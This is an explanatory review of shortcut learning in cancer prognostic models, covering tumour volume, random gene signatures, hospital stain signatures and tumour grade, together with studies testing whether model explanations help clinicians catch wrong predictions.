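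The developers interpreted the signature as a measure of heterogeneity within the tumour and linked it to the activity of genes involved in cell division. This interpretation was plausible because a tumour with many different populations of cells may be harder to treat. An oncologist could have concluded that the signature revealed something about the tumour's biology that its size did not.

Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, tested this by rebuilding the signature and randomly shuffling the brightness values among the voxels, the small blocks that make up a CT scan. They kept the doctors' outlines of each tumour, so the shuffling removed any meaningful texture but left the tumour's size and shape unchanged.

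| Information used | C-index in head and neck cancer |
|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.64 |
| Scrambled scans | 0.64 |
| Tumour volume alone | 0.64 |

Three of the four features turned out to be closely correlated with tumour volume (0.76 to 0.99), and their definitions show why. One of them, energy, is the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel in the tumour, so a larger tumour usually has more energy. Another, grey-level nonuniformity, sounds like a measure of texture. The usual calculation counts the runs of neighbouring voxels that share a brightness level. If there are n₁ runs at the first level, n₂ at the second and so on up to level k, then

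nonuniformity = (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

A tumour with 10 runs at each of 10 levels scores 10 × 10² / 100 = 10. A tumour twice as large with the same texture has 20 runs at each level and scores 10 × 20² / 200 = 20.

The developers had selected features that predicted survival and changed little between repeat scans or between doctors' outlines of the tumour. These criteria were sensible, but tumour volume does well on all of them, so the selection favoured features that partly measured volume. The features predicted survival less well after Welch and colleagues corrected them for volume.

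Putz and Fietkau point out some limits to the criticism. The original team had compared the signature with volume and found that adding the signature to volume improved the C-index significantly in all three outside groups, although only by 0.01 to 0.03. Welch and colleagues used different software and a different group of patients with head and neck cancer. They also found that the fourth feature, compactness, had little correlation with volume and added some prognostic information. Volume therefore accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the signature's accuracy.

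Six validations in outside patients had not revealed that the signature was measuring tumour volume, because large tumours are dangerous in every hospital. For the same reason, volume is not strictly a shortcut. But the explanation was wrong, and a hospital that adopted the signature would have done a lot of extra work to measure volume, which it could have measured directly. Putz and Fietkau report no harm to patients.

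Some later teams have tried to remove the influence of tumour size. *Uncontrolled Confounders May Lead to False or Overvalued Radiomics Signature* describes a kidney cancer signature that did not depend on tumour size or CT slice thickness and still separated patients into groups with different survival. However, the groups also differed in tumour stage, so the signature may add little to what doctors already know. Dividing a feature by volume doesn't always remove the influence of size. *Enhancing the stability of CT radiomics across different volume of interest sizes* describes a breast cancer study in which some features were still correlated with volume after correction.

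### Random genes that predict survival

Cancer researchers often use gene signatures to argue that a biological process matters in patients. They find genes whose activity changes when they alter the process in mice or cultured cells, then show that the activity of those genes is associated with patients' survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (Venet, Dumont and Detours, 2011) tested this argument on data from 295 breast cancer patients in the Netherlands.

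The researchers began with three gene signatures unrelated to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and the position of skin cells on the body. All three were significantly associated with survival. They then tested much larger numbers of genes and signatures.

| Genes tested | Share significantly associated with survival |
|---|---|
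| Single genes | 26% |
| 1,890 signatures from all fields of biomedicine | 67% |
| Random sets of the same sizes as those signatures | 77% |
| Random sets of more than 100 genes | over 90% |

If genes had no relationship with survival, only about 5% in each row would pass this test (P < 0.05). But most random sets of genes pass it, so a signature that passes has done no better than they have.

The researchers also collected 47 published breast cancer signatures, many of which came with an explanation such as stem cells, wound healing or a lack of oxygen. They compared each signature with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes, and counted it as better than random only if it beat at least 95% of those sets. Of the 47 signatures, 28 (60%) were no better than random, and 11 (23%) predicted survival worse than the median random set.

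The main reason is proliferation, the rate at which cells divide. Fast-growing breast cancers have a worse prognosis, and dividing cells change the activity of thousands of genes. A random set contains many genes that are weakly related to proliferation, and combining them strengthens the signal. Suppose each gene has a correlation of 0.2 with proliferation and the genes have nothing else in common. The average of n such genes then has a correlation with proliferation of

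0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.96/n)

This is 0.54 for 10 genes and 0.90 for 100.

To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues used the 131 genes whose activity most closely followed that of PCNA, a standard marker of dividing cells, in 36 normal tissues. In the patients' tumours, 58% of all genes correlated with this measure. When they subtracted the part of each gene's activity that the measure could predict, the published signatures lost most of their association with survival. When they shuffled the measure among the patients before subtracting it, as a control, the signatures predicted survival as well as they had originally, so the subtraction had not simply damaged the data.

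Some developers have tried to rule out proliferation by deleting known cell-division genes from their signatures. This doesn't work because many of the remaining genes carry the same information.

The people most likely to have been misled were scientists deciding which processes to study or target with drugs. If random genes predict survival as well as a stem-cell signature does, the signature's accuracy is no evidence that stem cells affect survival. Venet and colleagues report no harm to patients and stress that their results have no bearing on whether a signature is useful in the clinic, since it can predict accurately without revealing a mechanism. They also do not claim to have shown that proliferation drives breast cancer.

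*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends a signature for one type of breast cancer, raises several objections to Venet and colleagues' comparison of published signatures with random ones. It objects that they counted associations in either direction. This is a fair point, because a team that predicts in advance that high activity means worse survival should be right by luck only half as often. The paper also argues that a random signature might predict survival in one group of patients but would fail to do so in others. This is less convincing, because a signature that reflects proliferation can predict survival wherever proliferation does. Venet and colleagues also repeated their comparison in a second group of patients, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

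The problem may be smaller in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 of them, fewer than 1 in 4,000, were associated with survival in each of three groups of patients, and none of those was associated with survival in a fourth. This test was much stricter than a single comparison in one group, so the figures can't be compared directly with the breast cancer results. Developers can easily run the random-gene test in the cancer they are studying.

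### Slides that identify the hospital

Hospitals prepare and scan tissue slightly differently, and a network can learn to recognise these differences. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. It stayed above 0.85 after the researchers used standard methods to make the colours more alike. In *Biased data, biased AI*, which used 8,579 slides from more than 140 institutions, features from one network identified the institution with more than 86% accuracy.

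This matters for prognosis because outcomes also differ between hospitals. In an invented example, two hospitals each have 100 patients, and 40 die at hospital A and 20 at hospital B. A model recognises the hospital from the stain and gives every patient at A a risk of 40% and every patient at B a risk of 20%. It uses no information about the tumour. The AUC compares each of the 60 patients who died with each of the 140 who survived:

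| Pair | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Death at A, survivor at B | 40 × 80 = 3,200 | right |
| Death at B, survivor at A | 20 × 60 = 1,200 | wrong |
| Both at the same hospital | 40 × 60 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 | tied, so each counts as half |

The AUC is (3,200 + 2,000) / 8,400 = 0.62. Within each hospital it is 0.50, because all patients at the same hospital have the same prediction. The model is perfectly calibrated in these patients, so a calibration plot would not reveal the problem. A heatmap might not reveal it either, because the network could detect the stain's colour in the tumour itself.

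To measure how much this affects real models, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours and tested them in two ways. In ordinary cross-validation, they divided the patients into three parts and tested a network on each part after training it on the other two. Most hospitals then had patients in both the training and the test data. In the stricter version, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, they kept all of a hospital's patients in the same part.

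The networks could predict 56 of the characteristics in the ordinary test. In the stricter test, the AUC fell for 51 of these, and the networks could no longer predict 20. The AUC for progression within three years in squamous cell lung cancer fell from 0.589 to 0.485, no better than chance. In head and neck cancer it fell from 0.614 to 0.548. Characteristics that pathologists can see under the microscope, such as tumour grade, were much less affected.

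The networks' predictions of ancestry show how this could lead to unequal care. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The University of Chicago was the only hospital where most of the patients had African ancestry, and networks that had seen its slides in training were more likely to misclassify its patients of European ancestry, though the comparison included only three such patients. A survival model could use the same information to give patients a worse prognosis because of where they were treated. Howard and colleagues raise this as a risk and do not report that it has harmed anyone.

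The stricter test can hide a real biological relationship that exists at only one hospital, and the test patients may differ from the training patients in ways unrelated to slide preparation. The researchers think staining is the main cause, but acknowledge that scanners, tissue processing and differences between patients may also contribute.

### Biomarker models that depend on tumour grade

Networks that predict a molecular biomarker, such as a mutation, from an ordinary slide have a similar problem to those that predict survival, because biomarkers often occur together or are more common in high-grade tumours. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They found that the accuracy of such models varies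 substantially with the patient's other biomarkers and with features such as grade.

In colorectal cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene are more common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a type of faulty DNA repair. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI and 60 of them have a BRAF mutation, compared with 51 of the other 850. A model that detects only MSI would have an AUC of 0.72 for predicting BRAF mutations across all 1,000 patients, but 0.50 within each group.

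The difference between MSI and a BRAF mutation affects treatment. MSI makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the most common BRAF mutation with a different combination of drugs. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* warns that patients could receive the wrong treatment if a tool confuses the two, but it does not report that this has happened.

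In Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the networks the researchers had chosen. In reply, they trained more models on features from TITAN, a large network already trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports. The table shows the AUC from their reply for predicting TP53 mutations in endometrial cancer. The researchers trained the models on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) and also tested them on an outside collection, CPTAC.

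| Model | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Both models did worse among high-grade tumours, which suggests that some of their accuracy came from recognising grade. They also did worse in the outside patients, where grade and TP53 were related differently. One of the earlier networks did even worse. Its AUC in high-grade tumours fell from 0.70 in TCGA to 0.36 in CPTAC, so it ranked most pairs of patients in the wrong order. Dawood and colleagues attribute this drop to the different relationship with grade, but that can't be the whole reason, because all the tumours in this comparison were high-grade.

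For some biomarkers, the networks add little to what a pathologist already reports. The University of Warwick gives accuracy scores of just over 80% for the networks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models cannot yet replace molecular tests but could help doctors decide which patients to test first.

A model can also rely on a shortcut when the explanation for its result is biologically correct. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.885 for predicting oestrogen-receptor status from slides, and says this fits the known association between receptor-positive tumours and features such as lower nuclear grade. The explanation is plausible, but it would also fit a model that measured only grade. Testing the model among tumours of the same grade would show whether it has learned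 anything besides grade.

### Planting a fault on purpose

Researchers can't be certain of everything a real model relies on, so they sometimes test explanation methods by planting a known shortcut in the data. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the X-rays that showed an enlarged heart, and left the others untouched.

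The test images contained the same fault in the same proportion. The AUC rose as the fault became more common, and was almost 1 when every X-ray with an enlarged heart had it. The networks therefore appeared to improve as they relied more on the wrong information.

The researchers then compared five post hoc explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, with Attri-Net, an interpretable network that bases its prediction on the maps it shows the user. They measured how much of the fault lay in the 10% of the image that each method rated most important. A random map would include about 10% of the fault. They also compared each method's explanations of the same X-ray with and without the fault. These explanations should differ if the network relies on the fault.

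SHAP and Attri-Net did best overall. SHAP was very good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines, probably because it rates blocks of pixels, and a block can cover a small tag more easily than a long line. The gradient-based methods did poorly. One of them, guided backpropagation, highlighted the shortcut about as much whether or not the network relied on it, so its maps could not help a user identify a network that did.

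Sun and colleagues recount that earlier experiments had given conflicting results. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues found that many explanation methods could reveal a planted background in pictures of birds and dogs. In 2022, they tested four gradient-based methods on X-rays of hands and knees and concluded that the methods were ineffective at finding planted faults, particularly those the user did not already suspect.

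The 2022 results and those of Sun and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because gradient-based methods did badly in both. The user's knowledge also matters. Sun and colleagues knew exactly where the fault was, so they could calculate how much of it each map highlighted. They also used only images where they knew it had changed the network's answer. Someone who doesn't suspect a fault has to notice it on the map and realise that it isn't part of the disease. A hospital tag in the corner is easy to recognise, but a bright line across the chest could look like anatomy.

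Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image. A network might use signs of a patient's age from all over an X-ray, or the overall colour of a slide, and no region of a heatmap would look wrong.

All five attribution methods, including a variant of SHAP, did badly in the more recent watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. SHAP did better on chest X-rays, possibly because of the choice of images, the version of SHAP or the type of fault. Neither experiment involved cancer survival, so they don't establish which method would work best for a prognostic model.

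A team can run a similar experiment on its own model. It could add a small mark to most of the training slides from patients who died early and to few of the others, retrain the network and see whether the explanation reveals the mark. It should also train a second network with the mark on a random half of all slides, to check that the method doesn't highlight the mark when it is unrelated to survival. If the method misses a planted fault, a normal-looking explanation of the real model offers little reassurance.

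### Running the four tests

It helps to begin by writing down what the model is supposed to use and what else could predict the outcome in the same data, such as tumour size, grade, hospital, scanner or year of treatment. The team can then run these tests:

1. **Compare the model with a simple baseline.** Fit a model that contains only the suspected alternative, such as tumour volume, and test both models on the same new patients. Then add the complex model's score to the baseline and see whether the predictions improve. For a gene signature, the comparison should include random sets of the same number of genes. The team should also report how closely the predictions of the model and the baseline agree.

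2. **Evaluate the model within strata.** Calculate the AUC or C-index separately for patients at the same hospital, with the same grade or with tumours of similar size. These results can be very uncertain in small groups. With 20 deaths and 80 survivors, a useless model could easily have an AUC anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. The team can get a more stable figure by adding up the results for all pairs of patients who belong to the same stratum.

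3. **Randomise the supposed signal.** Destroy the information that the model is supposed to use and leave the suspected alternative intact, as Welch and colleagues did when they scrambled the scans but kept the tumour outlines. The team can run the original model on the scrambled data to see what it relies on, or retrain it to see whether the remaining information is enough. If the original model's accuracy falls, this is weaker evidence than if it stays the same, because a network can also fail simply because scrambled images look nothing like its training data.

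4. **Hold out whole hospitals.** Train the model on some hospitals and test it on others, so that no hospital contributes to both. Each part of the data should contain a similar proportion of patients with the outcome. Howard and colleagues wrote an optimisation program to arrange this and recommend that developers also report how much outcomes vary between hospitals.

A model that measured only tumour grade would have an AUC of 0.50 within each grade, even though grade is a legitimate prognostic factor. This would mean that the model adds nothing to grade, not that its predictions are wrong. To check whether a fall in AUC could be due to chance, the team can repeatedly divide the patients at random into groups of the same sizes as the strata and see how often the AUC falls as far. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts' to Identify Cancer* reports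 that Dawood and colleagues combined stratification with permutation tests, which are of this general kind.

No single test would find every fault.

| Test | Signature that measures tumour volume | Gene signature that measures proliferation | Model that recognises the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | Yes, with volume as the baseline | Yes, with proliferation or random genes | Only if the baseline includes the hospital |
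| Within strata | Yes, among tumours of similar size | Yes, among tumours with similar proliferation | Yes, within each hospital |
| Randomised signal | Yes, if the outlines stay the same | Yes, by replacing the genes with random ones | Partly, by scrambling the tissue but keeping its colours |
| Whole hospitals held out | No | No | Usually |

If the tests show that a signature mostly measures tumour volume, doctors can use volume instead. If they show that a model's predictions depend on which hospital the slides came from, the developers need to retrain it and test it again at hospitals that weren't in the training data, because its predictions may be wrong wherever the slides look different.

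## Testing whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong predictions

Even a faithful explanation makes no difference to patients if clinicians would make the same decisions without it. Researchers test whether explanations change decisions by showing clinicians predictions with and without them, and the most useful studies include some wrong predictions. Much of the evidence comes from outside cancer prognosis, including the large randomised trial described below.

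### Satisfaction, trust and correct decisions

Studies of explanations measure up to five outcomes: satisfaction with the explanation, trust in the model, agreement with its advice, the accuracy of clinicians' decisions, and how often clinicians reject wrong advice. An explanation can improve some of these and make others worse.

Suppose a model advises whether to admit or discharge 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, clinicians follow 70% of its advice. With one, they follow 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong.

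| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Correct decisions | 62 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Clinicians' accuracy rises by six percentage points, but only because they follow the model more often and it is usually right. They are worse at catching its mistakes, and simply telling them to trust the model could have had the same effect.

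Measuring clinicians' trust in a model is a poor substitute for observing their decisions. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Surveys can't detect how often clinicians accept wrong recommendations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for trust and clarity. Those ratings don't show that the heatmaps would improve clinicians' decisions.

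### A randomised trial with a deliberately biased model

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA* that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. American regulators had asked developers to make the logic of medical AI visible so that clinicians could review it. The trial concerned the causes of acute respiratory failure, not cancer.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients that included symptoms, examination findings, blood results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They saw two patients without AI advice, to establish a baseline, then six with advice. For three of the six, the advice came from a reasonably accurate standard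 model, and for the other three from a biased one. Participants were randomly assigned to see the advice alone (231 people) or with heatmaps (226).

Each biased model was faulty for one diagnosis and gave standard predictions for the other two. Copies of the trial's registry record, in BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* and at Syfrah, describe three biased models. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Another linked heart failure to a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third predicted COPD whenever the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray.

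The heatmaps gave clues that the pneumonia model was biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows an X-ray on which the model highlighted bones instead of the lungs because it was responding to signs of age, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

Accuracy without AI advice was 73.0%. The table shows accuracy with each kind of advice, and the change from that baseline in percentage points.

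| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss of accuracy caused by the biased model. They did not reverse all of it, because accuracy with heatmaps was still well below the baseline.

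The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was calculated across three assessments per patient, so these figures understate the drop on the diagnosis with the fault. If the biased advice affected only that diagnosis, accuracy on it fell by about 34 points.

The pneumonia heatmap could help only if a clinician noticed the highlighted bones, realised that they indicated age and concluded that the model was not using the lungs. A heatmap could have done little to expose the COPD fault if the filter changed the whole image. A bar chart with "age over 80" at the top would be easier to read, but it might not raise suspicion either, since pneumonia really is more common in old age. The trial therefore provides strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to catch this kind of fault, and weaker evidence about SHAP charts of clinical variables.

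### Cancer patients with an emergency the model could not see

A smaller study, *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2022), did use SHAP charts. It tested CORONET, a random forest that helps doctors decide whether to admit patients with cancer and COVID-19. The model predicts how severe the infection will become on a scale from 0 to 3, and recommends admission for scores above 1.

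Twenty-three health professionals, including doctors, nurses and a pharmacist, each decided what to do with ten invented patients. For the first five, they saw only CORONET's score and recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot comparing the patient with those in the training data.

CORONET wrongly recommended discharge for one patient in each set. Three days after chemotherapy for lymphoma, Daniel had kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome, a dangerous reaction to the rapid death of cancer cells. Christine also needed admission because of recent chemotherapy. CORONET was built to assess only the severity of COVID-19, so its recommendations did not account for these emergencies.

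Only 8 of the 23 participants (35%) overrode CORONET's recommendation for Daniel, which came without an explanation, and 12 (52%) overrode its recommendation for Christine, which came with one. When CORONET was right, between 87% and 88% of decisions were correct. The improvement from 35% to 52% is a difference of four people, and the explanation may not have caused it. Everyone saw the same patients in the same order, so Christine's emergency may have been easier to recognise.

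Wysocki and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations can reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. They base this conclusion on how long people took.

| Median time per decision | Followed the advice | Went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

The rise from 61 to 84 seconds was not statistically significant. Wysocki and colleagues read it as a sign that explanations made people think harder before disagreeing, but more time does not necessarily mean a better decision. The fall from 48 to 38 seconds was significant (P = 0.04). They see a risk of confirmation bias here, because people may have taken the chart as support for what they already thought. Participants could also have sped up because they were used to the task or had lost interest.

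The explanations did little to show people the model's limits. After seeing them, 57% of participants reported no change in their understanding of when and why CORONET gave wrong recommendations, and 17% said they understood this less. This is unsurprising, because a SHAP chart shows only the contributions of the model's inputs. The reason for admitting Christine was not one of those inputs, so the chart had no bar for it.

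Before the test, 20 of the 23 said they wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was, which CORONET did not report. A measure of uncertainty might not have helped with Daniel or Christine either, since a model can estimate the severity of COVID-19 with little uncertainty and still fail to detect the emergency.

### People who think they understand

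Clinicians can't use an explanation to find a mistake if they misunderstand what its numbers mean. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested this with QCancer, a tool for British general practitioners (GPs). QCancer estimates the risk that a patient already has an undiagnosed cancer, so it is not a prognostic model.

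The study compared SHAP charts with a simpler method called Occlusion-1 in 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Occlusion-1 changes one input to a baseline value, keeps the others fixed and measures how much the prediction changes. Some participants saw the Occlusion-1 results as a chart and others as text.

One invented patient, a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had trouble swallowing, had a predicted risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer of 31.9%. Participants read that her difficulty swallowing increased the risk by 30.8%, her age by 28.7% and her indigestion by 22.1%. With the three other inputs listed, these changes add up to about 108 percentage points, more than three times her total risk, so anyone who took them as shares of that risk would be badly confused. The figures are still correct, because each change is measured with all her other risk factors present,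 and the factors reinforce one another.

On a scale from 0 to 10, participants rated their understanding of the text higher than their understanding of the SHAP charts, both among the public (6.55 against 5.62) and among the students (6.73 against 6.18). The public also trusted the text more. Much of this preference may have been for the format rather than the content, because the public found Occlusion-1 easier to understand as text than as a chart with the same content. The students showed no such difference.

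Rago and colleagues then asked participants to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Based on the reported odds, about 32% of the public and 24% of the students answered correctly for SHAP, compared with about 24% and 39% for Occlusion-1. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. The question may have been too hard, but people who rated their understanding at 6 or 7 out of 10 mostly could not identify what the numbers meant.

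All the predictions were QCancer's own, and every participant saw an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations help people reject wrong predictions. Rago and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with GPs. In the first, GPs who saw QCancer's estimate changed how inclined they were to refer the patient in 26% of cases but reversed their decision in only 3%. The changed decisions were more consistent with clinical guidelines. In the second, adding a chart of each input's weight did not increase the GPs' trust in the tool or their use of its advice.

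Clinicians may also understand the chart but be unable to judge the features on it. In an interview study published in 2025, researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany an invented SHAP explanation for a planned tool. The tool would use PET/CT scans to detect early cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can be fatal, in people with lung cancer. The features on the chart were measurements of muscles, fat and organs.

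| Question | Answers from 13 clinicians |
|---|---|
| Is an explanation essential? | 7 essential, 4 "nice to have", 2 gave no relevant answer |
| Are you familiar with the features? | 7 yes, 5 partly, 1 no |
| Could you use them to judge whether the recommendation is valid? | 2 yes, 10 no, 1 did not comment |

The two who said yes were both nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but do not usually treat the patients. Some of the others who said they knew the features knew only their names. An oncologist given this explanation could not check it against an examination or a blood test, and would struggle to explain the alert to a patient. Thirteen interviews are too few to estimate how common this problem is, and the clinicians were describing what they thought they could do, not making decisions. However, a developer could find the problem with as little effort by showing a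 draft chart to a few intended users before building the tool.

### How specialists respond to wrong advice

Experienced specialists also follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

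| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that more senior trainees in breast imaging were much less susceptible to automation bias, although it involved only about 20 of them. Neither result shows how much an explanation would have helped.

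In an experiment described in the 2026 review of medical imaging, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The last increase was about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy also can't show whether the heatmap helped the surgeons reject wrong predictions, because it might have done so while making them doubt some correct ones.

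Specialists can also rely on a model too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looked for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can become malignant. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made the wrong diagnosis. A 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, which the nurses' pilot study cites, found that they relied more on correct than incorrect advice, but little on AI overall. An explanation could help doctors like these by persuading them to accept good advice.

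*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025) is the closest of these studies to an oncologist's treatment decisions. It examined how clinicians used AI advice when adapting radiotherapy for lung and liver cancer. Some dismissed the advice out of scepticism, while others considered it case by case and rejected it when they thought it harmful or suboptimal. The model's transparency influenced how they used the advice, as did their prior preferences, the patient's condition and the type of cancer. Rejecting advice that seems harmful protects patients only if the clinician's judgement is right, so a test needs cases with a known correct answer.

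### The case against explaining single predictions

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explanations can help in studying a model's general behaviour but should not reassure a clinician about an individual patient. The clinician usually cannot tell whether an explanation is right, so she judges it by intuition. The explanation can also be wrong when the prediction is right, so she has to consider errors in both. They want developers to show that a model is safe through thorough validation, which explanations cannot replace.

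A sensible-looking chart is weak evidence that an individual prediction is right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model is wrong about 10 of 100 patients, and that the chart looks odd for 3 of those 10 and for 9 of the other 90. A clinician who rejected every prediction with an odd chart would reject 3 wrong predictions and 9 right ones, and would accept the remaining 7 wrong ones. Validation would have revealed the 10% error rate without any charts.

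*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) accepts that explanations cannot replace validation but argues that the criticism applies mainly to images, where a heatmap doesn't show what the model recognised. A blood glucose result has a clear meaning, so a doctor who sees that the model treated a worrying result as harmless has a reason to doubt its prediction. She might also report the problem, and several such reports could reveal a fault that affects many patients.

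Clear labels are not enough for clinicians to spot wrong predictions, though the point about images is fair. CORONET's inputs were ordinary clinical measurements, and about half the participants still sent Christine home. A small bar for the glucose result also doesn't prove that it had no effect on the prediction.

Cinà and colleagues make a stronger case for giving explanations to developers, who can use them to discard a bad model before a costly trial. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) gives the example of a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. Like the timing of blood tests, such visits depend on a hospital's routines. A developer has time to remove the input, retrain the model and test it again, which a doctor at the bedside can't do.

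Others argue that explanations help clinicians with ambiguous cases or help them learn. In the CORONET study, 52% of participants said that explanations made the tool more helpful when they were unsure what to do, and 22% said explanations made it less helpful. The overall change fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056), and the study did not measure whether unsure participants made better decisions. Wysocki and colleagues also suggest that explanations taught less experienced staff something, but they did not test anyone's knowledge. The experiment in which pathologists learned to recognise tumour cells beside fat provides better evidence of learning, because it tested them on new images.

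### Designing a fair test

To test fairly whether explanations help clinicians spot a prognostic model's wrong predictions, researchers need predictions they know are wrong. These are hard to identify. If a model gives a patient a 20% risk of death and she dies, the estimate may still have been right. Researchers can solve this by planting a fault in a well-validated model, as others have done to test explanation methods. For example, they could make the software read ten positive lymph nodes as one, and choose patients whose estimated benefit from chemotherapy falls below the level at which doctors would offer it because of the error. The original model provides the right estimate for comparison, and the explanation must come from the faulty version.

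The test should include some faults that are visible in the explanation and some that aren't. A SHAP chart could show an incorrect node count, but it wouldn't show that baseline survival was out of date or that the model had no input for heart failure. The researchers should report the results for each kind of fault separately. They should also keep wrong predictions fairly rare, since participants who see one in every three cases will soon become more suspicious than they would be at work.

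Before the test, specialists who did not build the model should agree on the correct decision for each patient. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes a good precedent from intensive care. The researchers tried out six simulated patients on other doctors, who agreed with the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe advice 93% of the time.

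The participants should be the people who would use the tool, such as breast oncologists for a chemotherapy decision. Chance should determine which of these they see:

- the patient's details alone
- the details and the prediction
- the details, the prediction and the explanation
- the details, the prediction and a false explanation

Comparing the second and third groups shows what the explanation adds. Each patient should appear in every group, in random order, so that an easy case can't make the explanation seem helpful, as Christine's may have done. The false explanation works like a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one way to make it, which is to shuffle the contributions among the features without telling the doctors. If clinicians decide equally well with the true and the shuffled charts,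 the content of the true chart isn't helping them.

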